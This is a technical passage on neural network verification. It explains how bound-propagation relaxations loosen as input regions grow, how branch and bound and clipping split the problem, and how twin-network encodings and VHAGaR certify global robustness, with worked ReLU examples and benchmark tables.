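All the weights are 1, −1 or 0. The input region is a box of half-width r around the point where every input is 0.5, so the true maximum is 0.5 + r.

The two unstable neurons in the first layer have the inputs x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₄. Both range over [−2r, 2r], so each has a gap of r. The verifier therefore bounds a and b from above by 0.5 + 2r, which is too high by r, and from below by 0.5 − r, which is exact. Subtracting gives a range of [−3r, 3r] for a − b, although the true range is [−2r, 2r]. The gap of the second-layer neuron is then 1.5r, when the true range would have given r. Substituting back to the inputs gives

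max(a, b) ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1.5r ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4 + 2.5r ≤ 0.5 + 3.5r.

| Half-width r | True range of a − b | Computed range of a − b | True maximum | Computed bound | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | [−0.1, 0.1] | [−0.15, 0.15] | 0.55 | 0.675 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 (whole domain) | [−1, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | 1 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

The first layer contributes r of the total looseness of 2.5r. The second layer would add another r even with the correct range for a − b, and the widened range adds the remaining 0.5r.

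The bound gets looser with each further round. For 2ᵏ inputs compared in k rounds, the same calculation gives a looseness of 2(1.5ᵏ − 1)r. That is 4.75r for eight inputs and 8.125r for sixteen, while the true maximum stays at 0.5 + r.

Loose bounds can also make a verifier treat a stable neuron as unstable. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [0.55, 0.95], and x₃ and x₄ in [0.05, 0.45]. The true range of a − b is [0.1, 0.9], so the second-layer neuron is always active. But the computed range is [−0.1, 1.1], so the verifier relaxes the neuron. This raises the output bound from 1.15 to 1.2, while the true maximum is 0.95. Counts of unstable neurons, including those by Fukuda and colleagues, are based on computed ranges, so they can include stable neurons.

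Tang proves a general version of this calculation for relaxations whose lower line is parallel to the upper one. The looseness is at most the sum of all unstable neurons' gaps, each multiplied by the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient when backward substitution reaches it. In the four-input example, the coefficients are 1 for the second-layer neuron and ½ for each of the two in the first layer, so the sum is 1.5r + 0.5r + 0.5r = 2.5r, which equals the looseness found above. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) similarly proves that the output error of any layered approximation is at most the sum of each layer's own error times the factor by which later layers can stretch it. This inequality takes each layer's own error as given, but in bound propagation those errors also grow, because each gap depends on ranges computed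 from earlier layers.

Deeper networks do not always have looser bounds. Tang considers networks of width d in which every weight is 1/dᵖ and every bias is zero. Only the first layer needs relaxing, because all later inputs are non-negative. Each later layer multiplies the error by d¹⁻ᵖ, so as layers are added, the error grows without bound if p < 1 and shrinks toward zero if p > 1. Tang calls this a phase transition, but the true outputs scale by the same factor, so the relative looseness stays the same. In the repeated maximum, the true output range has width 2r at every depth, so the looseness also grows relative to that range.

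Verifiers could reduce the compounding by recomputing the hidden ranges more carefully, but this takes a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues note that hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. Existing tools therefore tend to compute the hidden ranges once at the start and then optimise only the final bound.

### Smooth activations and products

The ReLU's gap grows in proportion to the range because of the kink at zero. For a smooth function whose second derivative never exceeds M in absolute value, a chord between two points of the graph strays from it by at most Mw²/8, where w is the horizontal distance between the points. Doubling the range can therefore quadruple the error. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) enclose each polynomial activation between two parallel lines with the slope of such a chord. The tightest lines with that slope are at most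 Mw²/4 apart. Smooth activations are therefore easy to relax on small regions, but they lose this advantage quickly as the region widens. For tanh and the sigmoid, the growth eventually stops because their outputs stay between fixed limits, but polynomials have no such limits.

Bounds on products also loosen as the region grows. In a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, an attention head scores each token by multiplying a query vector by a key vector, and both can depend on the input. If two factors range over intervals of widths w₁ and w₂, even the tightest convex relaxation of their product can be off by w₁w₂/4. Doubling both widths quadruples this error.

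*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that relaxing one operation at a time adds up each operation's worst second-order error, even when no single input produces all of those errors. Ataei instead relaxes a head's query, keys and values jointly. On every one of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, this gave tighter bounds than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty. On whole GPT-2 blocks, CROWN's looseness closely followed the excess that the theory predicts.

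### When does looseness prevent a proof?

A pass fails to prove a true property only when the looseness exceeds the slack. As the region grows, the looseness tends to rise, and the slack can only shrink or stay the same, because the larger region contains every input of the smaller one. For example, on a box of half-width r around the centre, the claim "the output is at most 1.1" has a slack of 0.6 − r. The claim is true for both the two-input and the four-input maximum on the whole domain, where r = 0.5. For the two-input maximum the looseness is r, so one pass proves the claim only up to r = 0.3. For the four-input maximum the looseness is 2.5r, and the limit falls to about r = 0.17.

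A weaker claim can be proved despite the same looseness. On the whole domain, the four-input network has a computed upper bound of 2.25, so a single pass proves "the output is at most 2.5". The claim's slack of 1.5 exceeds the bound's looseness of 1.25. The direction of the claim also matters. "The output is never negative" has no slack, since the output is 0 when all four inputs are 0. One pass still proves it on the whole domain because the lower bound is exact.

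For an image classifier, the slack of a local property is the smallest margin, anywhere in the region, by which the correct class outscores every other class. This margin falls to zero when the region reaches a decision boundary. If the region extends past the boundary, the property is false and tighter bounds cannot prove it. A limit on a controller's output, such as the permitted acceleration in the cruise-control example, can keep its slack over the whole input domain if the output stays well inside the limit.

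## How many pieces must a large region be cut into?

A single pass proves the claim "max(x₁, x₂) is at most 1.1" on a box of half-width 0.3 around the centre of the unit square, but not on the whole square. Branch and bound can prove it on the whole square by splitting the square into smaller pieces and bounding each piece separately. The proof is complete once the looseness on every piece is no greater than that piece's slack. The number of pieces depends on how quickly the looseness falls as the pieces shrink, and on how much of the region has little slack.

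### Splitting inputs and splitting activations

A verifier that uses branch and bound keeps a list of undecided subproblems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes each entry as a box of inputs paired with a set of neurons whose states the verifier has fixed. The list starts with one entry, the whole region with no fixed neurons. The verifier takes an entry, splits it and computes a bound for each part. It drops the parts where the bound proves the property and returns the others to the list. The search ends when the list is empty, which means the property holds, or when the verifier finds a counterexample.

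An input split cuts the box, usually by halving one side. A simple rule is to halve the longest. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, replace this with a rule that aims to reduce the relaxation error of the unstable neurons. A smaller box narrows the range of every neuron that depends on the halved input, so many triangles shrink at once and some neurons become stable. The boxes are independent, which suits graphics processors. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at the same time.

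An activation split divides the problem by the sign of an unstable neuron's input z, without changing the box. One subproblem adds the condition z ≤ 0 and replaces the ReLU with zero. The other adds z ≥ 0 and replaces the ReLU with z, so neither needs a triangle relaxation for that neuron. The two conditions cover every value of z, so proving both subproblems proves the original one, as *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) points out. Verifiers can split smooth activations such as tanh in the same way, but this narrows the neuron's range without making the function linear.

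The choice between input splitting and activation splitting depends mainly on the number of inputs. Halving every side of a box once produces 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST image with 784 pixels. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, report that input splitting works well on small problems but requires a lot of computation when there are many inputs, and is ineffective on convolutional networks. They developed a quickly computed rule for choosing a ReLU to split instead of an input. Most later work uses input splitting for controllers and activation splitting for image classifiers.

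### How many boxes does the maximum need?

The maximum of two numbers is a simple enough function that we can count the boxes exactly. Suppose the verifier keeps the boxes square by halving both sides of every undecided box, which splits it into four.

If the line x₁ = x₂ does not pass through the inside of a box, the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is stable and the bound is exact. If the line runs through the box from corner to corner, the upper bound is too high by w/2, where w is the side length.

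For the claim "at most 1.1", the first pass returns a bound of 1.5, so the verifier splits the square into four boxes. The two boxes off the diagonal have an exact bound of 1 and the lower-left box has a bound of 0.75, so all three satisfy the claim. The upper-right box has a bound of 1.25 and must be split again. Its new upper-right box has a bound of 1.125, and splitting that one lowers the bound to 1.0625. The proof takes three splits, each adding three boxes, so the region ends up in 10 pieces. The claim "at most 1.05" needs one more split, which makes 13 pieces.

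In general, the verifier has to halve the sides k times, until w = 2⁻ᵏ is at most 2δ. It then proves "at most 1 + δ" with 3k + 1 boxes. The count grows slowly because only the top corner of the square is close to the threshold.

A different claim about the same function is much more expensive. The maximum can also be written as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and a user might want to prove that the first formula never exceeds the second by more than δ:

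x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) ≤ δ.

The left-hand side is zero everywhere, so the slack is δ at every point of the square. On a diagonal box with side w, the computed bound is again w/2 if the verifier tunes the slope α of the lower line to ½. (CROWN's default slope of 1 gives w, which requires another round of halving.) But now the verifier must split every box on the diagonal until w is at most 2δ. It splits one box in the first round, two in the second and four in the third, and has 3 · 2ᵏ − 2 boxes after k rounds.

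| δ | Boxes for "the maximum is at most 1 + δ" | Boxes for "the formulas differ by at most δ" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 19 | 190 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 1,534 |

Halving δ adds three boxes to the first count and roughly doubles the second. The region and the looseness per box are the same in both columns, and both claims would take only a few lines of VNN-LIB.

With no slack, halving never finishes. The claim "the maximum is at most 1" is true, but the bound on the upper-right box is always 1 + w/2, which is above 1 however small the box gets. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) uses the same function to show this problem. For the same reason, a verifier that only halves boxes is not complete for ReLU networks. Kern and colleagues acknowledge this about their own solver.

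Hjort and Rezine solve this by cutting the square along the line x₁ = x₂, where the neuron changes state. Their tool rotates the coordinates so that the cut is parallel to an axis, then bounds each half. The upper bound is still 1.5 in the rotated coordinates, because the tool replaces each triangular half with a rectangle. But this pass shows that the neuron is stable in each half. The tool then runs a second pass in the original coordinates with the neuron's state fixed, and gets the exact bound of 1 with only two pieces.

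For neurons in deeper layers, the boundary between the two states is usually not a flat surface in the input space. The tool has only linear lower and upper bounds on such a neuron's input, so it may need a third piece for inputs where the sign is still unknown. On the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, Hjort and Rezine's method needed up to 100 times fewer splits than ReluVal, an older tool that cuts parallel to the axes. Their method is not guaranteed to terminate for every network, and each cut requires solving small linear programs over the inputs.

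### What happens with more inputs?

The diagonal of the square is a crease, the set of inputs at which a ReLU switches between inactive and active. In two dimensions a crease is a line, but with d inputs it has d − 1 dimensions and can pass through a very large number of boxes.

To see how many, let every input lie between 0 and 1, and let

s = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d − d/2.

The claim ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) − s ≤ δ is the counterpart of the claim about the two formulas, since the left-hand side is always zero. On a box with side w centred on the crease, each input can move s by w/2 in either direction, so s ranges over [−dw/2, dw/2]. The gap of the triangle is then dw/4, and with the best slope for the other neuron this is also the looseness of the bound. The verifier can prove the claim on the box only if

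w ≤ 4δ/d.

At that size, about d/(4δ) boxes fit along each edge of the domain. The crease extends in d − 1 dimensions, so it passes through roughly (d/4δ)ᵈ⁻¹ boxes. This estimate ignores constant factors, the boxes away from the crease, and the rounding of w to a power of two.

| Inputs d | Rough count for δ = 0.1 | Rough count for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 56 | 225 |
| 5 | 24,000 | 390,000 |
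| 6 | 760,000 | 24 million |
| 10 | 4 trillion | 2,000 trillion |

Each extra input raises the count in two ways. It widens the range of s, so the boxes have to be smaller, and it adds a dimension to the crease. With d inputs, halving δ multiplies the count by 2ᵈ⁻¹, which is 16 for five inputs and 512 for ten.

Splitting on one activation is enough to prove the same claim for any number of inputs. If ReLU(s) is active, it equals s, and the left-hand side becomes −ReLU(−s), which is never positive. If ReLU(s) is inactive, it equals zero, and the left-hand side becomes −ReLU(−s) − s. Replacing ReLU(−s) with its slope-1 lower bound, −s, then gives an upper bound of zero. The verifier needs only these two subproblems, where input splitting would need thousands or trillions.

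This example is close to the worst case for input splitting, because the crease depends equally on every input and the slack is small all along it. If a neuron's crease depends on a single input, one cut in the right place makes the neuron stable on both sides. Trained networks have many creases with different orientations, and most of them are not close to the threshold of a given property. The formula cannot predict how many pieces such a network needs, but it explains why *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* rejects input splitting because of the input dimension and splits neurons instead.

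### Why does activation splitting also become expensive?

Each unstable neuron has two possible states, so U unstable neurons have up to 2ᵁ combinations of states. Zhou and colleagues give this as the worst-case number of subproblems for an exact verifier that distinguishes the states. Making one more neuron stable in advance halves that number. In the relational MNIST problems from the previous section, an average of 406 neurons were unstable when every input was perturbed, which gives up to about 10¹²² combinations.

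A verifier rarely needs to examine every combination of neuron states, because many subproblems have a good enough bound long before every neuron's state is fixed. How soon this happens depends on the order of the splits. The network that finds the maximum of four numbers has three unstable neurons, two in the first layer and one in the second. Suppose the claim is that the maximum is at most 1.

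If the verifier splits the last neuron first, the output in each subproblem is the maximum of just one pair. One more split in each subproblem identifies the larger input, so four subproblems are enough. If the verifier starts with the two first-layer neurons, the last neuron is still unstable in all four resulting subproblems, so it must split each of them again, which makes eight. For sixteen inputs, working from the output backwards takes 16 subproblems, while working from the inputs forwards takes 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

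In a trained network, the best order in which to split neurons is not obvious, so verifiers use scoring rules that estimate how much each split would improve the output bound. The exact solver Reluplex postpones splitting. It searches for a counterexample by repeatedly repairing neurons that violate their ReLU equation, and splits only those it has had to repair too often (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2018, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*). In the worst case it still has to check every combination of splits. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes two other ways to limit the search: tightening the bounds after each split and discarding subproblems that no input can satisfy.

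Large input regions are hard for both input splitting and activation splitting. Input splitting must examine more boxes, and activation splitting must consider more combinations because more neurons are unstable. If the network has few inputs, input splitting has one advantage on such regions, since neurons throughout the network become stable as the boxes shrink, without the verifier having to split each one.

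### Clipping away what is already proved

Each pass of plain branch and bound produces a linear bound over the whole box, but the verifier uses only the bound's most extreme value. If that value is too high, the verifier splits the box and starts again, even though the linear bound may already prove the property on much of the box. Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the linear bound to remove the proved part.

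A verifier can prove that max(x₁, x₂) is at most 1.1 on the unit square in five passes, without splitting, by shrinking the box after each pass. The first pass gives the upper bound (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which proves the claim wherever x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.2. Any counterexample must therefore have x₁ + x₂ > 1.2. Since neither input exceeds 1, both must be greater than 0.2, so the verifier can shrink the box to [0.2, 1] on each side. A second pass over this smaller box proves the claim wherever x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.4, which raises the lower limits to 0.4. Three more passes complete the proof. Halving the boxes instead takes 13 passes, including those over boxes that are later split.

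Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. In general, the unproved part of a box satisfies a linear constraint a·x + c ≤ 0. To find the new limit for one input, the verifier sets every other input to the end of its interval that makes the constraint easiest to satisfy, and solves for the remaining one. For a box with midpoint x̂ and half-widths ε, an input xᵢ with aᵢ > 0 gets the upper limit

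xᵢ ≤ (−c − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (aⱼx̂ⱼ − |aⱼ|εⱼ))/aᵢ,

unless its old limit was already lower. If aᵢ is negative, the same expression gives a lower limit.

Clipping works better after a split than before it, because the verifier can apply the constraint to each new box separately. For example, after the first split of the unit square, the lower-left box contains only points with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. None of them satisfies x₁ + x₂ > 1.2, so the verifier can discard the box without another pass. Zhou and colleagues call this change of order "reordering".

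Relaxed clipping loses precision because the remaining region has to be a box. Suppose there are ten inputs between 0 and 1, and a pass proves the property wherever they add up to 7 or less, which is more than 98% of the domain's volume. Relaxed clipping still cannot move any of the limits, because any single input can be 0 while the other nine add up to more than 7.

Complete clipping keeps the constraint itself and uses it to tighten the ranges of individual neurons. Suppose a neuron has the linear lower bound a·x + c, and the unproved inputs satisfy g·x + h ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, adding β(g·x + h) can only lower the expression at those inputs, so the minimum of the sum over the box is still a valid lower bound. The verifier looks for the β that makes it as high as possible:

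max over β ≥ 0 of (a + βg)·x̂ − Σⱼ |aⱼ + βgⱼ|εⱼ + c + βh.

This expression is a concave, piecewise linear function of β. Its maximum is at β = 0 or at one of the breakpoints −aⱼ/gⱼ, so the verifier only has to sort the breakpoints and find where the slope changes sign. The result is exact for one constraint. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time, which gives a valid bound but not always the best one.

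The same procedure works for activation splits, because fixing a neuron's state also restricts the inputs. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons whose pre-activations are z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, where x₁ lies in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1]. At first both neurons are unstable, and z₂ can be as high as 5. If the verifier fixes the first neuron as inactive, then 7x₂ must be at least x₁ + 6, which is possible only in a small corner of the box. In that corner z₂ is at most −3, so the second neuron is also inactive and doesn't need to be split.

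Complete clipping has to be fast because the verifier may use it on millions of subproblems. On one ACAS Xu property, one round of it took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor. The linear programming solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for results of similar accuracy, even when Zhou and colleagues stopped it after ten iterations.

Clipping does not help with every property. For the claim about the two formulas for the maximum, the tuned bound on a diagonal box is w/2 at every point. The bound therefore proves the claim either on the whole box or nowhere in it, so clipping cannot remove just part of the box.

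### What splitting costs on the benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on the three competition benchmarks they found hardest for input splitting. The acasxu benchmark contains the collision-avoidance networks, lsnc contains stability properties of neural controllers, and nn4sys contains networks that replace components of computer systems, such as database indexes. The baseline was α,β-CROWN without clipping. The times in the table are totals for all the properties each version proved.

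| Benchmark | Version | Properties proved | Subproblems | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | No clipping | 138 | 7.15 million | 281 s |
| acasxu | Complete clipping | 139 | 1.53 million | 169 s |
| lsnc | No clipping | 40 | 142 million | 115 s |
| lsnc | Complete clipping | 40 | 5.33 million | 84 s |
| nn4sys | No clipping | 194 | 4.44 million | 1,581 s |
| nn4sys | Complete clipping | 194 | 2.14 million | 2,846 s |

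Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 79% on acasxu, 96% on lsnc and 52% on nn4sys, but it proved only one additional property. The baseline could already prove most of these properties, so the number proved could not increase much.

The subproblem count is also a poor guide to running time. On lsnc, the baseline examined an average of 3.6 million subproblems per property but took less than three seconds per property. It processed about 1.2 million subproblems per second there, but only about 2,800 per second on nn4sys. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the running time, because the extra work on each subproblem took more time than it saved. Relaxed clipping with reordering was faster, at 1,166 seconds.

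The number of subproblems varies widely between properties, which averages obscure. One hard acasxu property accounted for 5.47 million of the baseline's 7.15 million subproblems, while the easier ones needed about 12,600 each. Complete clipping reduced the hard property's count to about 112,000 and its time from 19 seconds to less than four. It also proved a property on which the baseline had timed out, taking seven seconds and about 531,000 subproblems. On the easier properties, it halved the number of subproblems but saved no time.

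The image benchmarks, which use activation splitting, needed far fewer subproblems. For the CIFAR-100 networks, the version without clipping averaged about 1,500 subproblems per proved property, and clipping reduced this to about 150. Clipping also raised the number of proved properties from 119 to 126, out of at most 168 that could be true. These are local properties of much larger networks, so each subproblem takes longer to bound. The averages also exclude properties that the verifier could not prove.

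Clipping more neurons does not always help on these networks either. For one CIFAR-10 network, Zhou and colleagues found that clipping every unstable neuron reduced the average number of subproblems from about 6,100 to 1,900, but doubled the time and caused a timeout. Clipping only the 20 most important neurons in each layer reduced the average to about 4,500, took almost the same time as no clipping, and proved two more properties than the baseline.

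### A billion subproblems for one quadrotor

Control engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V(x) to every state x of a system. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers V, the system moves towards the target. When the controller and V are both neural networks, a verifier can check whether V decreases from every state in a box.

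The margin by which this property holds shrinks to zero as the state approaches the target, because V has less room to fall. At the target, V is already zero and does not change. Splitting the region into smaller pieces cannot fix this, so Li and colleagues add a small tolerance to the condition in their tutorial.

Zhou and colleagues tested three stability tasks with a time limit of three days. The task definitions come from *Two‑Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025). The cartpole, a cart that balances a pole, has four state variables, and the quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, has six. The times below come from Zhou and colleagues' paper and presentation slides.

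| Task | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 27 minutes | 8 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Quadrotor | Timed out | 58 hours, 2.63 billion subproblems | 22 hours, 1.11 billion subproblems |
| Quadrotor, larger region | Timed out | Timed out | 29 hours, 1.47 billion subproblems |

Both quadrotor tasks timed out without clipping and were proved with it, though only complete clipping could prove the one with the larger region. Unlike the competition results, these results show clipping making new properties provable. They also show how quickly the required computation can grow, since the quadrotor has only two more state variables than the cartpole.

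Even these proofs do not cover every state in the box. For the first quadrotor task, Zhou and colleagues checked only the states where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001, or between 2.0 and 2.1 for the larger region. These states form a thin shell around the region that the system should not leave. The shell has little volume, but in six dimensions it is close to a five-dimensional surface, and the verifier has to cover it with boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes. As with the crease, the number of boxes that touch the surface grows roughly with the fifth power of 1/w, which probably explains part of the computation required.

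## Why is comparing two runs of a network harder to prove?

Global robustness compares a network's outputs on two inputs that are close together but can lie anywhere in the domain. A verifier that bounds the two runs separately must allow for every output each run can produce over the whole domain. Its bounds are then as loose as for any other property of a large region, even when the two outputs can differ only slightly.

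### One neuron, two copies

The smallest example is a network with a single neuron, f(x) = ReLU(x). Two inputs x and x′ lie in [−1, 1] and differ by t = x′ − x, where |t| ≤ 0.1. The ReLU never changes faster than its input, so the two outputs also differ by at most 0.1. A user's claim that they differ by at most 0.2 is therefore true, with a slack of 0.1. By symmetry, the verifier only needs to show that f(x′) − f(x) ≤ 0.2.

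Using separate intervals, each output lies in [0, 1], so the difference could be as large as 1. That difference would require x′ = 1 and x ≤ 0, which are much more than 0.1 apart.

**Separate triangles with shared inputs.** The verifier now keeps the constraint x′ ≤ x + 0.1. It replaces f(x′) with its upper line, (x′ + 1)/2, and f(x) with the two lower edges of its triangle, which together give max(0, x). The difference is then at most

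(x + 1.1)/2 − max(0, x),

which is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.55. At that point the relaxation lets one copy output 0.55 for an input of 0.1, while the other outputs 0 for an input of 0. Nothing ties the error in one copy to the error in the other. CROWN also reaches 0.55 if it tunes the slope of the lower line to ½, but its default slope of 1 gives 1.05, which is worse than interval arithmetic.

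**A relaxation of the difference.** Because the ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input, the output difference d = f(x′) − f(x) always lies between 0 and t. If t ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u, two straight lines enclose all the possible pairs (t, d):

l(u − t)/(u − l) ≤ d ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, so d ≤ (t + 0.1)/2 ≤ 0.1. The bound of 0.1 equals the true maximum and proves the claim in one pass.

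The three methods check the same claim and differ only in the relaxation. In the next table, the inputs are still at most 0.1 apart, but the domain, [−r, r], varies.

| Half-width r | Separate intervals | Separate triangles | Relaxed difference | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For inputs at most δ apart, separate triangles give (r + δ)/2, which grows with the domain. The relaxed difference depends only on δ.

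With activation splitting, the separate triangles can also be enough for the proof. If x′ ≤ 0, then f(x′) = 0 and the difference cannot be positive. If x′ ≥ 0, then f(x′) = x′, and since f(x) is at least x, the difference is at most t. This takes only two subproblems, but the number can double with every further unstable neuron, and a second copy of the network doubles the number of neurons.

### Where a relaxed difference is still loose

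The relaxed difference does not account for where in the domain the two inputs lie. Take the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is just x written with two neurons. Its true output difference is at most 0.1, but relaxing each neuron's difference gives an upper bound of t + 0.1, where t is the difference between the inputs, and this can reach 0.2. To reach 0.2, the first neuron would have to rise by 0.1 while the second falls by 0.1. This is impossible because the first change requires both inputs to be non-negative and the second requires both to be non-positive. Using separate triangle relaxations for the two runs gives a much looser bound of 1.05.

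*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) introduced this relaxation for global robustness. Earlier work placed two copies of the network side by side and connected them only at the inputs and outputs. The interleaved encoding also adds a difference variable for every hidden neuron.

Their worked example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and two hidden neurons, with inputs z₁ = x₁ + ½x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − ½x₁. The output is ReLU(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden neurons' outputs. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2. Writing Δ for the change between the two runs, Δz₁ and Δz₂ each lie in [−0.15, 0.15], so the relaxation gives

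Δh₁ − Δh₂ ≤ (Δz₁ − Δz₂)/2 + 0.15 ≤ 0.25.

The last neuron's relaxation uses a slightly wider range, [−0.3, 0.3], and gives an upper bound of (0.25 + 0.3)/2 = 0.275, which is 1.38 times the true maximum.

For copies connected only at the ends, Wang, Huang and Zhu report that the output difference ranges from −2.85 to 1.5, which is 10.9 times as wide as the true range. This looks like a mistake, because they also bound each output between 0 and 1.44, so the outputs cannot differ by more than 1.44. Solving the linear program with their stated neuron ranges gives ±1.34, which is 6.7 times as wide as the true range. The advantage of interleaving is therefore smaller than reported, but still large.

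Bounds on the differences between the two runs also get looser with depth. If a verifier tracks only the ranges of the differences, each layer multiplies them by the absolute values of its weights, whether or not the neurons involved are active. The verifier can recover some precision by bounding each run as well. When a neuron is inactive in both runs, its output difference is zero, and when it is active in both, the difference passes through unchanged. On a large input domain, the verifier can determine the state of fewer neurons, so this helps less.

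### From a few dozen neurons to a few thousand

The first attempts used the exact solver Reluplex. *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced it, reports proofs of global robustness only for small networks. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) put the limit at a few dozen neurons, compared with several hundred for local robustness. They attribute this to the second copy of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and to the larger input domain, which leaves fewer of them with a fixed state. Reluplex relied on finding fixed ReLUs to avoid splitting into cases.

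Katz and colleagues recommended, for the time being, local versions of the property, which need only one copy of the network. Even local queries could be slow at the time. They checked how far the scores of a 300-neuron collision-avoidance network could move near five chosen inputs, and one of these checks took over ten hours on a single machine and two and a half hours on five machines.

Five years later, Wang, Huang and Zhu compared their interleaved method with Reluplex and with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, MILP encodes neurons exactly by using a variable that is 1 or 0 depending on whether a neuron is active. The interleaved method analyses a few layers at a time, relaxes most neurons and keeps the exact encoding for a selected few. The table gives the largest possible change in one output. The first four networks predict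 fuel consumption from inputs that may change by 0.001, and the last classifies MNIST digits whose pixels may change by 2/255.

| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Exact MILP | Interleaved method | True change | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |
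| 5,824 | – | – | 3.5 h | at least 0.519 | 1.521 |

Where no exact answer was available, the certified bound was compared with the largest change found by searching around the images or records in the dataset. For the biggest network, the bound is almost three times that change. The true maximum lies between the two, so we don't know how loose the bound is.

A loose bound can still be useful if the application can tolerate enough error. In the same paper, a neural network estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images, and a cruise controller uses the estimate. The controller stays safe as long as the estimate is off by at most 0.14. Wang, Huang and Zhu proved that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at most 0.0568, for any image in which each pixel lies between its given lower and upper limits. Adding the network's ordinary error of 0.0730 gives 0.1298,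 just inside the limit. However, 0.0730 is the worst error they found in their dataset, so the safety argument depends partly on sampling.

### What does VHAGaR's gap of 1.9 mean?

A classifier's answer may still change even when there is a limit on how far its scores can move. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) therefore defines the property through confidence, the margin between the score of the chosen class and the next highest score. Its tool, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest confidence above which a given change to the image never alters the classification. The search covers every possible image, including meaningless noise.

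VHAGaR encodes two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program and adds relations between corresponding neurons. For example, if the change blacks out a square of pixels, the pixels outside the square are equal in both copies, and those inside cannot be brighter in the changed copy. If a first-layer neuron has only positive weights on the pixels inside the square, its value in the changed copy cannot be higher than in the original. VHAGaR extends such relations to later layers where the signs of the weights allow it. It also runs an adversarial attack on many inputs at once to give the solver a good starting point.

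With a three-hour limit, the gap between the lower and upper bounds averaged 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The table shows four results for an MNIST network with 550 neurons. Each figure is an average over pairs of classes, given as a percentage of the highest confidence that any input can reach.

| Change to the image | VHAGaR's bounds | VHAGaR's time | Marabou's bounds after 3 hours |
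|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 black square in a corner | 9–9% | 0.8 min | 4–300% |
| 9 × 9 black square near the centre | 36–36% | 1.2 min | 10–195% |
| Shift by 1 to 3 pixels each way | 93–93% | 3.8 min | 5–212% |
| Every pixel changes by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 180 min | 3–181% |

An upper bound above 100% guarantees nothing, because no input can have a confidence that high. Marabou's average upper bound was above 100% in every comparison in Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tables. The gap of 154.7 therefore means that Marabou proved nothing useful on average, rather than that it proved a weaker version of VHAGaR's result.

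The relations between the copies account for most of VHAGaR's speed. Removing only the attack made the tool 1.7 times slower, while removing both the attack and the relations made it 78.6 times slower. With a 3 × 3 black square near the centre, the version with relations found the exact answer in 0.9 minutes, while the plain mixed-integer program had only reached bounds of 4% and 24% after three hours. Both versions encode the same two networks and the same property for the same kind of solver.

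An exact proof can still give a weak guarantee. For the shifted images, the network is robust only above 93% of its maximum confidence, but the most confident images in the dataset average 30%, so the proof covers almost no image that anyone would want to classify. Tighter bounds would not help, since a stronger claim would be false. VHAGaR also had more difficulty when every pixel could change independently, because then no pixel is guaranteed to be the same in both copies or to be larger in a particular one. The largest network it analyzed had 2,077 neurons.

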